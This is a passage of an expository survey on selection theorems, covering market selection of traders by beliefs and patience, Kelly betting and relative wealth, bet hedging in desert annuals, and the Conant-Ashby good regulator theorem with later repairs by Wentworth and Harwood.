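The picture changes when traders decide for themselves how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that, among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper and the others lose their place in the market. A discount factor measures patience, as the weight a trader gives to consumption one period later. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then proved that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives when markets are *complete*, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible contingency. In the simplest case, where the states are independent draws from fixed probabilities, a trader's survival index is

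s = ln β − D,

where β is the discount factor and D is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, in the sense that their consumption shrinks to zero. The utility function does not appear in the formula, so a log investor has no special advantage.

This happens because, as Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) explains, traders with different fixed beliefs disagree about which infinite sequences of events are possible. Someone who is certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run gives zero probability to every sequence in which it comes up 60% of the time, and will sell any claim to consumption in those sequences. If only one trader has correct beliefs, only that trader keeps a claim on what actually happens. Attitudes to risk also matter less as prices approach the true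 probabilities. Once prices match those probabilities, no bet has a positive expected return. If the economy's total resources are also constant, all investors with correct beliefs and some aversion to risk will stop betting, however cautious or bold they are. A trader with any other belief keeps betting, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) shows in its own model that the logarithm of such a trader's wealth falls on average.

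A trader with wrong beliefs can still take over the market by being more patient. On the 60/40 coin, believing that the coin is fair lowers a trader's index by 0.020. A trader with this belief and a discount factor of 0.97 has an index of −0.0506, while a trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.0513. The more patient trader therefore takes over, and the price of a bet on heads settles at the wrong value of one half.

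Markets can select even among traders who all eventually learn the truth. Suppose that all traders are equally patient Bayesians whose models include the truth, but that some have more unknown parameters to estimate. Under some technical conditions, the traders with more parameters learn more slowly and vanish, even though their disadvantage in log likelihood grows only with the logarithm of time.

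These theorems also assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds. If the economy grows or shrinks without limit, the survival index again depends on the shape of the utility function, and an investor with less accurate beliefs can outlast one with more accurate beliefs.

### When nobody can bet against a mistake

Real markets don't offer a claim on every contingency. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example with a single asset, which two traders buy from a third. One buyer knows that the asset will double their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The buyers' utility functions lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from one half at date 1 to 1.7% at date 11.

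Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it isolates the cause, which is that the accurate buyer can see the mistake but has no way to profit from it. In a slightly different version, adding a security that pays out in only one of the two states makes the market complete, and the optimist vanishes. Blume and Easley also credit Sandroni with observing that even incomplete markets favour traders with log utility and correct beliefs. So log investors can have an advantage in incomplete markets that they lack in complete ones.

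Another argument for the survival of mistaken traders, made by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann in 1991, is that overconfident traders take more risk and earn higher average returns, so a lucky few keep the group rich even though most do badly. Blume and Easley replied that this conclusion depends on letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, each overconfident trader's share eventually shrinks to nothing, and so does the group's. The mistake is like using expected wealth to judge a gambler who stakes everything.

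### Short horizons and relative wealth

The market theorems describe the very long run. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) asked which strategy gives an investor the largest expected share of total wealth after a limited time, when the investor has one rival with a fixed strategy. An investor's share of wealth behaves like the frequency of a gene variant in a population. Orr, a population geneticist, had already studied a single period in *Evolution, finance, and the population genetics of relative wealth*, and the 2018 paper built on that work.

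In Lo and colleagues' numerical example, a risky asset doubles or halves with equal probability and a safe asset keeps its value. Kelly's rule is to put half of one's wealth in the risky asset. Suppose that the rival puts in only 40%, and that the investor wants the largest expected share of total wealth after one period. Solving their equation for this case shows that the best fraction to invest depends on the investor's starting share. An investor who starts with 10% of the total wealth should put 90% of their own wealth in the risky asset, one who starts with half should put in about 50%, and one who starts with 90% should put in 46%. If the rival puts in 60% instead, the investor who starts with 10% should put in only 10%.

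Breiman's argument about wealth ratios helps explain these numbers. A poor investor's expected share is roughly proportional to the expected ratio of their wealth to the rival's. Against a Kelly bettor, that expected ratio is the same for every stake. It rises with the stake against a more cautious rival, so the poor investor gambles, and it falls with the stake against a bolder one. An investor who owns most of the wealth has more to lose than to gain by betting differently from the rival, and so keeps their stake closer to the rival's.

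A longer horizon doesn't necessarily bring the best stake back to Kelly's. In simulations of up to 101 periods, Lo and colleagues found that the best fixed stake did not converge to Kelly's value of one half. In the infinite limit, every strategy with a higher growth rate than the rival's captures all the wealth, which makes many strategies equally good. Kelly's rule is still the only strategy that is a best reply to itself, meaning that an investor whose rival follows it should follow it too.

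Lo and colleagues kept Kelly's compounding and his independent, identical rounds, but dropped the infinite horizon and the goal of absolute growth. A process that selected investors by their expected share of wealth after a few rounds would favour different bets for the rich and the poor. Lo and colleagues suggested an experiment in which fruit flies would lay eggs on orange-scented or pineapple-scented food, and the experimenters would vary how many eggs they kept from each.

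### Seeds that wait

If a genotype multiplies by a different factor each year, its numbers after many years are its starting numbers times the product of those factors. Its growth per year approaches the geometric mean of the factors, which is highest when the expected logarithm of the yearly factor is highest, as in Kelly's calculation. The genotype's "bet" is the proportion of its offspring that develop in each of several ways. Biologists call the mixture *bet hedging* when it lowers average success in a single generation but also makes success less variable.

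The geometric mean matters only when all carriers of the genotype have the same luck. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, contrast drought, which strikes a whole herd at once, with predation, which mostly strikes its members separately. In a large population, separate risks average out within each year. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* draws the same distinction and connects shared risk to Kelly's criterion.

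The standard example is a model of annual plants that the biologist Dan Cohen published in 1966. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, describe a simple version. A seed that germinates in a good year leaves Y new seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year leaves none. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year with probability V. If a fraction q of seeds germinates each year, the population multiplies by (1 − q)V + qY in a good year and by (1 − q)V in a bad one. When a fraction p of years are good, the best germination fraction is

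q* = (pY − V)/(Y − V),

or zero if this is negative. Take Law and Xue's values, Y = 4 and V = 0.9, and suppose that half of all years are good.

| Seeds that germinate | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Long-run growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 35.5% (best) | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
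| 80% | 3.38 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| All | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

A lineage whose seeds all germinate has the highest average growth but dies out in the first bad year, while one whose seeds never germinate shrinks by 10% a year until it is extinct. The best mixture of germination and dormancy grows by 8% a year. If each seedling instead had its own independent 50% chance of failing, a large population whose seeds all germinated would double every year, and dormancy would only slow its growth.

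Cohen's model, like Kelly's, assumes that growth compounds over repeated, independent rounds. The plant doesn't need to know the odds, because selection can tune the germination fraction as long as genotypes differ in it. The model leaves out crowding, which would stop a real population from growing by a constant factor.

Desert annuals provide a field test. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* compares germination fractions observed in the field with those a model predicts to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no variant with a different fraction could spread. Three traits account for 90% of the variance in the predicted fractions and 69% of the variance in the observed ones: the survival rate of dormant seeds and two measures of how yield depends on rain. Species whose dormant seeds survive well germinate less, as Cohen's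 formula implies, but the plants hold back considerably more seed than the model predicts. According to the fitted equations, a species with average traits germinates about 43% of its seeds, compared with a prediction of about 71%. A species whose dormant seeds survive better by one standard deviation germinates about 29%, compared with a prediction of about 58%.

A comparison of living species can't show selection happening. A single trait also may not reveal how much a plant hedges. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* finds that dormancy can replace other forms of hedging. In its model, a plant that keeps more seeds dormant from year to year does best by taking more risk with when its other seeds germinate within the season.

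### The value of a forecast

Kelly's gambler with a private wire also has a biological counterpart. Bergstrom and Lachmann consider an organism that must develop into one of two forms, each of which survives in only one kind of year. If the two kinds of year occur 60% and 40% of the time, the fastest-growing genotype produces the two forms in the same proportions, just as Kelly's gambler spreads money over the outcomes of a race. A perfectly reliable cue about the coming year would raise the genotype's growth rate by the entropy of the environment, 0.971 bits per generation. Its numbers relative to a genotype without the cue would then almost double each generation, however many offspring the survivors leave. An unreliable cue raises the growth rate by the *mutual information* between cue and environment, which is the average reduction in the environment's entropy from observing the cue.

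The equality no longer holds when a mismatched organism can survive. In the seed example, a perfect forecast raises the growth factor from 1.08 to 1.90 a year, a gain of 0.82 bits, while the entropy of the environment is 1 bit. The gain is smaller than the entropy because a seed that wrongly stays dormant in a good year will probably survive and can germinate later. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the entropy is always an upper limit on the value of a cue. If one form does best on average by a wide enough margin, the fastest-growing genotype doesn't hedge, and a forecast adds growth only in years when that form is wrong.

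*Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) proves a result closer to a selection theorem. It considers two kinds of year and two forms of organism, with the overall frequency of each held fixed. Under these conditions, any change of strategy that raises population growth also raises the mutual information between form and environment. The result is behavioural because it describes how well the organisms' development matches the years but does not specify how they achieve the match.

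Law and Xue studied one way in which seeds might predict the coming year without any sense organ. In their simulations, good spells end at random, while bad spells last about five years. A seed's age then helps to predict the coming year, because selection has removed most of the lineages that germinated at the wrong time. Populations whose germination fraction varied with seed age grew faster than populations with a constant fraction. Law and Xue then varied how many ages a seed could distinguish, which is in effect the size of its memory. Growth rose with each additional age but soon levelled off once the memory was longer than a typical bad spell. When they drew each year independently of the last, seed age did not help to predict the next one, and a constant fraction did best.

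## The good regulator theorem of 1970

Unlike Kelly's theorem, which is about growth, the good regulator theorem is about control. A regulator is the part of a system that chooses an action in order to control an outcome, such as a gardener who heats or airs a greenhouse according to the weather. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that the best possible regulator, if it uses no unnecessary randomness, always takes the same action in the same state. This is much weaker than what they set out to prove, which was that a good regulator has to be a model of whatever it regulates.

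### The claim and its reception

By 1970, researchers were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. They generally saw a model as a useful but optional aid to control. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that it was necessary. Their title makes the claim about every good regulator. In the abstract, they restrict it to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, but add that these must be "isomorphic" with the system they regulate. Two systems are isomorphic when their parts correspond one to one and stand in the same relations. Conant and Ashby thought this settled the old question of whether the brain models its environment. The brain regulates its owner's surroundings for the sake of survival, so they concluded that it "must" model them.

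The Santa Fe Institute chose the paper for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, with Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* as its introduction. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have cited the theorem as proving, or at least strongly supporting, the claim that a good controller needs an internal model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) still relies on it for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has anything to do with machine consciousness, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

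People who have worked through the proof tend to be less impressed. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he wrote down his own guess at its core. Wentworth thought the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) repeats the complaint that the paper's definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) took inspiration from the 1970 paper's idea of a model as an isomorphism, but judged that the theorem depends on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

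### The setup

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the day's weather. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, such as the temperature in the greenhouse. A fixed function ψ determines the outcome from the action and the state:

Z = ψ(R, S).

The states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator sees the state and follows a policy P(R | S). Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before any error appears. When icy air blows past a cow, for example, its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and reacts before the blood cools.

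Conant and Ashby first defined a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome inside a set G of good outcomes. For a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who has to allow for the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight, G contains the cases in which the shot hits. They then mentioned two other measures of success and adopted the second, the entropy of Z, so G plays no part in the theorem. A regulator is *optimal* if no other policy gives a lower entropy. One advantage of entropy is that it applies even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

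"Model" proved harder to define. Conant and Ashby considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map that is accurate only in its connections. They found no natural boundary between models and other things. "Isomorphism" had nearly as many meanings, and they admitted that an author could assert almost anything, including their own title, "and then ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions." They finally defined R as a model of S if some function h gives the action from the state, so that R = h(S).

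### The proof

The main step in the proof is the lemma that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must lead to the same outcome.

Suppose that they don't. In some state s, the regulator takes action r₁ on some occasions, which leads to outcome z₁, and r₂ on others, which leads to z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of these two outcomes, counting all states, and suppose that p₁ is at least as large as p₂. Now let the regulator take r₁ a little more often in state s, and r₂ a little less often, so that a probability of δ moves from z₂ to z₁. The entropy of Z then changes at the rate

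dH/dδ = log₂ [(p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)].

This is negative, because z₂ is now less likely than z₁ and the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The change lowers the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. If z₂ is the more likely outcome, the same argument applies in the other direction. The argument works because entropy is *concave*. If you plot it against the share of the time that the regulator takes r₁, the curve bends downwards everywhere, so its lowest point is at one of the ends.

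So under any optimal regulator, the state determines the outcome. It needn't determine the action, since two actions may lead to the same outcome. The second step is to pick, for each state, one of the actions that the regulator takes there and have it take that action every time. This doesn't change the outcomes, so their entropy stays the same. Conant and Ashby regarded the discarded randomness as unnecessary complexity. Their simplest optimal regulator has none, so its action is a function of the state, R = h(S).

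Conant and Ashby also assumed, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Alfred Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that the proof works without this assumption.

### A greenhouse with three kinds of weather

Suppose half of all days are frosty, a quarter are mild and a quarter are hot. The gardener can turn on a heater, do nothing or open the vents. The table gives the resulting temperature in the greenhouse.

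| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty (1/2) | warm | cold | cold |
| Mild (1/4) | hot | warm | warm |
| Hot (1/4) | hot | hot | warm |

One gardener tosses a fair coin on frosty days to choose between the heater and doing nothing, does nothing on mild days and opens the vents on hot ones. The greenhouse is warm with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4 and cold with probability 1/4. The entropy of the outcome is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits.

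The coin toss leads to two different outcomes in the same weather, so by the lemma this gardener can't be optimal. Using the heater on every frosty day keeps the greenhouse warm all year, which gives an entropy of 0 bits. Never using it makes the greenhouse cold half the time, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The coin-tosser's entropy is 0.811 bits, which is above the 0.5-bit average of the other two, as concavity implies.

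On mild days, doing nothing and opening the vents both keep the greenhouse warm. A gardener who uses the heater in frost and the vents in heat, but tosses a coin on mild days, is therefore optimal, although the weather doesn't determine the action. The second step of the proof replaces the coin toss with a fixed choice. If the gardener always does nothing on mild days, each kind of weather has its own action, but if the gardener always opens the vents, mild and hot days share one. Both gardeners count as simplest optimal regulators under the theorem, so it doesn't establish the one-to-one correspondence claimed in the abstract.

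### A regulator that ignores the weather

Now replace the vents with insulated shutters that keep the greenhouse warm in any weather.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Shutters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty (1/2) | warm | cold | warm |
| Mild (1/4) | hot | warm | warm |
| Hot (1/4) | hot | hot | warm |

A gardener who closes the shutters every day without looking outside achieves an entropy of 0 and uses no randomness. The action is still a function of the weather, because a function may give the same value for every input. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this gardener is therefore a model of the weather, although the gardener's actions carry no information about it. The theorem doesn't distinguish this gardener from one who uses the heater in frost, does nothing on mild days and closes the shutters in heat. The second gardener's actions carry 1.5 bits of information about the weather, which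 is its entire entropy.

Thobani makes the same point with a golfer on a green sloped so that every putt goes in. The golfer may as well always hold the putter at 63 degrees. The putter's angle is then a constant function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model where the hole is in any interesting sense.

Conant and Ashby did add, in their comments on the proof, that the regulator might be only a *homomorphism* of the system. A homomorphism can merge several states into one if it preserves the relations between them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe the idea as a model that behaves like a coarse-grained version of what it models. A map that shows only a country's regions is coarse-grained in this way, and it is still useful because neighbouring regions remain neighbours. But the states in the proof have only probabilities,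 with no relations such as adjacency or order in time to preserve, so any function counts as a homomorphism.

### The regulator already has the state

The policy P(R | S) takes the state as its input, so the 1970 proof does not cover how to infer the state from incomplete evidence. In most practical cases, that inference is the difficult part of modelling a system. Wentworth noted that a regulator could copy the state it receives and count as a model.

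The original theorem assumes that the regulator sees the whole state, so it doesn't cover Harwood's example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator can see only the first five. It also assumes that the outcome is a fixed function of the action and the state, which excludes a greenhouse whose temperature depends partly on chance. These restrictions rule out most regulators that anyone would want to study. In Wentworth's repairs and Harwood's generalisation, the regulator has only some evidence about the state.

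Even on its own terms, the theorem constrains only the regulator's behaviour, since a card with three lines on it would be enough to run the greenhouse. The word "simplest" doesn't narrow down the regulator's internal structure much. In the proof it means only that the regulator doesn't randomise, so a table with a million arbitrary entries is as simple as a one-line rule.

### Only the simplest regulators

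The title is about every good regulator, but the gardener who tosses a coin on mild days does as well as any other without being a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such cases, but replied that any optimal regulator that isn't a model is unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the paper therefore doesn't strictly prove its title, even in its own terms. The lemma holds for every optimal regulator, but it concerns the outcome, and only the second step concerns the regulator's action.

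Thobani also doubts that removing randomness always makes a regulator simpler, since a device that never varies could take more work to design than one with a little noise in it. For example, a gardener who must do the same thing with the vents on every mild day needs a rule for those days, while one who opens them when in the mood needs no instructions.

The restriction is more serious if we treat the result as a selection theorem. Suppose some process keeps the regulators that give the lowest outcome entropy and discards the rest. It will remove the gardener who tosses a coin in frost, but not the one who tosses a coin on mild days, since the greenhouse is warm either way. To select for R = h(S), the process would also have to penalise randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby did not describe a selection process, so anyone who applies the theorem to brains or trained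 networks has to argue separately that evolution or training would favour this kind of simplicity as well as low entropy.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

Entropy depends only on how probability is spread over the outcomes, not on which outcomes they are. If we swapped "warm" and "hot" throughout the first greenhouse table, the same gardener would still be optimal, with an entropy of 0, and the plants would overheat every day. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proves a similar point by constructing two controllers that score identically on a set of information measures, although one always corrects the disturbance and the other always does the opposite. Without noise, the first succeeds every time and the second never does.

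Minimising entropy can even favour the worse outcome. Suppose that a gardener can cover seedlings at night or leave them uncovered. On one night in ten, a storm kills them whatever the gardener does. On other nights, they survive if covered and die if not. If the gardener always covers them, they survive on 90% of nights, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.469 bits. If the gardener never covers them, they always die, so the entropy is 0 and this policy is the good regulator by Conant and Ashby's definition.

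A commenter on Harwood's post objected that a criterion that ignores what the outcome is doesn't look like regulation. Harwood replied that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. For example, a room whose temperature is equally likely to be anything from −25°C to 75°C averages 25°C, but it isn't well heated. Thobani reports a reviewer's similar suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that the designer could choose the range. This defence works when the regulator can guarantee a particular good outcome, because doing so reduces the outcome's entropy to 0 and is therefore optimal, but it fails for the seedlings, because the gardener can guarantee only the bad outcome.

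Wentworth's stronger defence was that we can choose the variable whose entropy the regulator minimises. Suppose we want to maximise the expected value of a utility U that has an upper limit. We can subtract a constant to make every utility negative without changing which policy is best. Let Z be a string of random coin tosses whose entropy is −U bits, so that a utility of −2 produces two tosses of a fair coin. (A biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit.) Bad results produce long, unpredictable strings, so a regulator has to avoid bad results to keep the entropy of Z low. Wentworth concluded that minimising the entropy of Z is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

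The equivalence isn't quite exact, because uncertainty about the utility itself adds to the entropy of the string. A policy that always yields a utility of −2 gives an entropy of 2 bits. A policy with equal chances of −1 and −2 has a higher expected utility, −1.5, but its entropy is 2.5 bits, an average of 1.5 for the tosses plus 1 for not knowing how many there will be. Scaling up the utilities fixes this. If we multiply them all by 10, the entropies become 20 bits and 15 + 1 = 16 bits, so the better policy has the lower entropy. When there are finitely many possible utilities, the extra term can't exceed the logarithm of their number, so a large enough multiplier makes it negligible.

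A utility goal can therefore be restated as entropy minimisation, but Wentworth accepted that the 1970 proof fails for his construction, because the coin tosses make Z random even when the action and the state are fixed. Harwood's version of the theorem allows random outcomes, so it can be combined with Wentworth's construction. The designer must still specify the utilities, which supply the information about good and bad outcomes that Conant and Ashby left out when they dropped the set G.

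## Repairing the theorem: when memory must hold a posterior

The 1970 theorem describes a regulator that observes the state directly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from February 2021, Wentworth gave the regulator only evidence about the state, and then added a memory. He proved that, under four conditions, a regulator that stores as little as it can while acting as well as possible must store the posterior over the state.

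### Evidence instead of the state

Wentworth's smallest repair gives the regulator an observation X that determines the state S. Suppose the gardener reads an outdoor thermometer, and any reading below zero means frost. Conant and Ashby's proof still works, and its conclusion is less trivial. The simplest optimal gardener does the same thing at −2°C as at −6°C, because the difference doesn't affect the greenhouse. Wentworth thought Conant and Ashby had probably intended this version. The proof doesn't show that the gardener ever works out whether there is a frost, since a card listing an action for every degree would lead to the same behaviour.

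Most evidence is less conclusive than this. In Wentworth's next version, the observation can leave the regulator unsure of the state, and the goal is high expected utility instead of low entropy. After observation x, the expected utility of action r is

Σ P(s | x) u(r, s), summed over the states s,

where u(r, s) is the average utility of taking action r in state s. The observation enters this formula only through P(s | x), which is the posterior. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem and have the same best actions. The formula assumes that the observation affects the outcome only through the state and the action.

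For example, suppose a frost would kill plants worth $100, and the gardener can save them by running a heater all night for $20. The gardener should run it whenever the probability of frost is above 20%. If a clear sky at dusk and a north wind each make frost 30% likely, the gardener should run the heater after either. If each makes frost exactly 20% likely, running the heater and leaving it off have the same expected cost, so an optimal gardener could run it after one sign and not the other. Wentworth excludes such a gardener by appealing to simplicity, as Conant and Ashby did, because treating the two signs differently gains nothing. The action of the simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the posterior.

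However, the posterior needn't be a function of the action. This gardener does the same thing whether the probability of frost is 30% or 90%.

### Low entropy with incomplete evidence

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same result held for a regulator that minimises entropy, as in the 1970 theorem. A regulator that maximises expected utility can deal with each observation separately, because its overall expected utility is the average over observations. Entropy doesn't average this way, because the outcome can be predictable given each observation but very unpredictable overall.

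Suppose two forecasts, A and B, are equally common. After forecast B, the greenhouse will be warm or hot with equal probability, whatever the gardener does. After forecast A, the gardener can either make it cold for certain or leave it warm or hot with equal probability. If we consider only the days with forecast A, making the greenhouse cold is better, because the entropy is 0 bits instead of 1. But over all days, that choice leaves the greenhouse cold half the time, warm a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. The other choice gives 1 bit. So the best action after one forecast depends on what happens after the other. Wentworth compared this to problems of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

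In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proved that the result holds for entropy too. His proof picks one observation, x₀, and keeps the regulator's behaviour after every other observation fixed. Let Q₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if the regulator always takes action r₁ after x₀, and let Q₂ be the distribution if it always takes r₂. A regulator that takes r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise produces the mixture

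P(Z) = q Q₁(Z) + (1 − q) Q₂(Z).

As in the 1970 proof, the concavity of entropy means that at least one of the fixed choices is better than randomising, unless Q₁ and Q₂ are identical. In the example, a gardener who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions after forecast A gets an entropy of 1.56 bits, which is worse than with either action alone. If Q₁ and Q₂ are identical, the simplicity requirement again rules out randomising.

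It remains to show that observations with the same posterior get the same action. Suppose a regulator takes r₁ after one observation and r₂ after another, although both lead to the same posterior. The difference between the observations carries no information about the state, so using it to choose between r₁ and r₂ is like tossing a coin, and the argument against randomising applies again. The choices after different observations still depend on each other, which makes the best policy harder to find but doesn't affect the proof.

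Harwood stressed that his theorem and Wentworth's expected-utility version are behavioural, meaning that the regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior and then forgotten the observation. "Posterior" here only means a conditional probability, and the regulator needn't have or update any beliefs. It may even ignore the observation, like the gardener who always closes the shutters.

### A memory between two pieces of information

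Wentworth's last version, which readers came to call the gooder regulator theorem, does constrain what the regulator stores. The regulator receives an observation X, stores a memory M that is a function of X, and then loses access to X. Later, an input Y determines which decision problem the regulator faces, and the regulator chooses an action using only M and Y. In Wentworth's calculation, Y is independent of X and the state S, so it gives no further evidence about S.

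The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility exactly.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to carry the earlier part forward until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. The later input can set enough different problems. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, there must be at least one possible value of Y for which the best action differs.

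Under these conditions, the memory is equivalent to the posterior over S given X, meaning the regulator stores the same thing after two observations exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

To prove this, suppose that two observations lead to different posteriors. By the last condition, some problem that might arise has a different best action after each observation. If the regulator stored the same thing after both, it would act the same way when that problem arose, and so be wrong after at least one of them. An optimal regulator must therefore store different things after the two observations.

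Now suppose the two observations lead to the same posterior. Whichever problem Y selects, the same actions are then best after both. If the regulator stored a different memory for each observation, it could replace them with a single memory and act just as well. That would lower the entropy of M, so the regulator wasn't storing as little as it could.

Wentworth kept the proof short by assuming there is only one optimal strategy. When several actions can be equally good, the last condition has to require a problem for which no single action is optimal after both observations.

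Statisticians have a closely related result. They call a summary of data *sufficient* if the rest of the data adds no information about the unknown quantity once you have the summary. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026) restates a theorem that goes back to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. For finite data, a summary allows decisions as good as those made with the full data, in every finite decision problem, exactly when it is sufficient. The posterior is a sufficient summary, but so is a complete copy of the data. Wentworth's regulator can't keep that copy because it has to store as little as possible.

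### A trader with a notebook

Suppose a trader reads one of four equally likely reports each morning, writes a note and throws the report away. In the evening, the trader learns the price of a share that pays $1 if some event occurs, and can buy one share or none. The table gives the probability of the event after each report and the best decision at two prices.

| Report | Probability of the event | At 50 cents | At 65 cents |
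|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | don't buy | don't buy |
| B | 0.2 | don't buy | don't buy |
| C | 0.6 | buy | don't buy |
| D | 0.7 | buy | buy |

If the price is always 50 cents, the trader needs only two notes, one for reports A and B and another for C and D. The notes are equally likely, so their entropy is 1 bit. If the price may also be 65 cents, the trader must also distinguish C from D. The three notes then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and their entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Copying the full report would take 2 bits, but the extra half bit would only distinguish A from B, which doesn't help with any bet on this event.

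The notes for the two-price problem match the three possible posteriors, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. A trader who has written down "0.6" and forgotten the report should still give the event a probability of 0.6, so the note is as good as the report.

Memories with the same number of bits can differ in usefulness. A trader who uses separate notes for A and B but the same note for C and D also stores 1.5 bits, but can do no better than the trader with 1 bit. The forum writer paulom explains such cases in *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information* with another theorem of Blackwell's. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when you could produce the second by processing the first, perhaps with added noise. In paulom's version for regulators, only information about the state counts, so separating A from B adds nothing.

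### How rich the set of problems must be

When the state is a single event that either occurs or doesn't, satisfying the condition on Y takes one price between each pair of neighbouring probabilities, so three different posteriors require two prices. When there are more than two possible states, any two different posteriors assign different probabilities to at least one state. A bet on that state, at a price between the two probabilities, has a different best decision under each posterior.

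Bets at a single price generally aren't enough. In the example, a trader who only ever sees a price of 50 cents makes the same decisions whether their probability is 0.6 or 0.7. Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that act over time. Even perfect decisions on even-odds bets don't generally reveal the probabilities behind them, but decisions at many different thresholds do.

But a single problem can be enough if the regulator has many actions to choose from. Suppose the trader makes one even-money Kelly bet each evening and can bet either for or against the event. The stake, as a fraction of wealth, is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the event and a negative number means a bet against it. The trader stakes 60% of their wealth against the event after report A or B, 20% on it after C and 40% on it after D. Each probability gives a different stake, so this bet separates every possible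 posterior, and Y never has to vary. The trader has to be able to bet on both sides, because a trader who could bet only on the event would stake nothing at a probability of either 0.2 or 0.4.

Conversely, even infinitely many problems may not be enough to force memory to hold the full posterior. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) considers a choice between two actions whose outcomes are points on a plane, where each goal is to minimize the expected squared distance from a target point. Expanding the square shows that the difference between the actions' expected squared distances depends on the evidence through only three numbers: the two coordinates of the difference between their average outcomes, and the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. A regulator that remembers these three numbers can choose correctly for every target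 on the plane. It can forget everything else about the posterior, such as whether an action's outcomes form one cluster or several.

The number of problems therefore matters less than whether they test every difference between posteriors. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield recognised that the task matters in a similar way. Their *causal states* group histories of a process that lead to the same probabilities for its future. They noted that it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule doesn't use causal states at all. But the best rule for predicting the process indefinitely far into the future does use them.

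Wentworth's condition is demanding if S stands for the whole environment. A gardener whose problems all concern frost has no reason to remember evidence about the bus timetable. We can apply the theorem to this gardener by defining S as the weather, but the "model" is then only as broad as the problems the gardener might face.

### What the memory contains

Wentworth concluded that the memory "definitely has to store exactly the posterior." Paulom objected that the theorem guarantees only a label for each posterior. Suppose the four reports gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.9 instead. The trader would need the same three notes for the same reports and would buy at the same prices. So we can't tell from the notes alone whether the event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.55 after report C.

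Paulom's own view was that the posterior is in the memory and the policy together. If we could watch the trader respond to every possible price, the highest price they would pay after each note would reveal the probability. In this sense, an optimal trader must take the right probabilities into account. But the trader doesn't have to work them out from the morning's report, since a designer or a selection process could have built them into the rule for using the notes.

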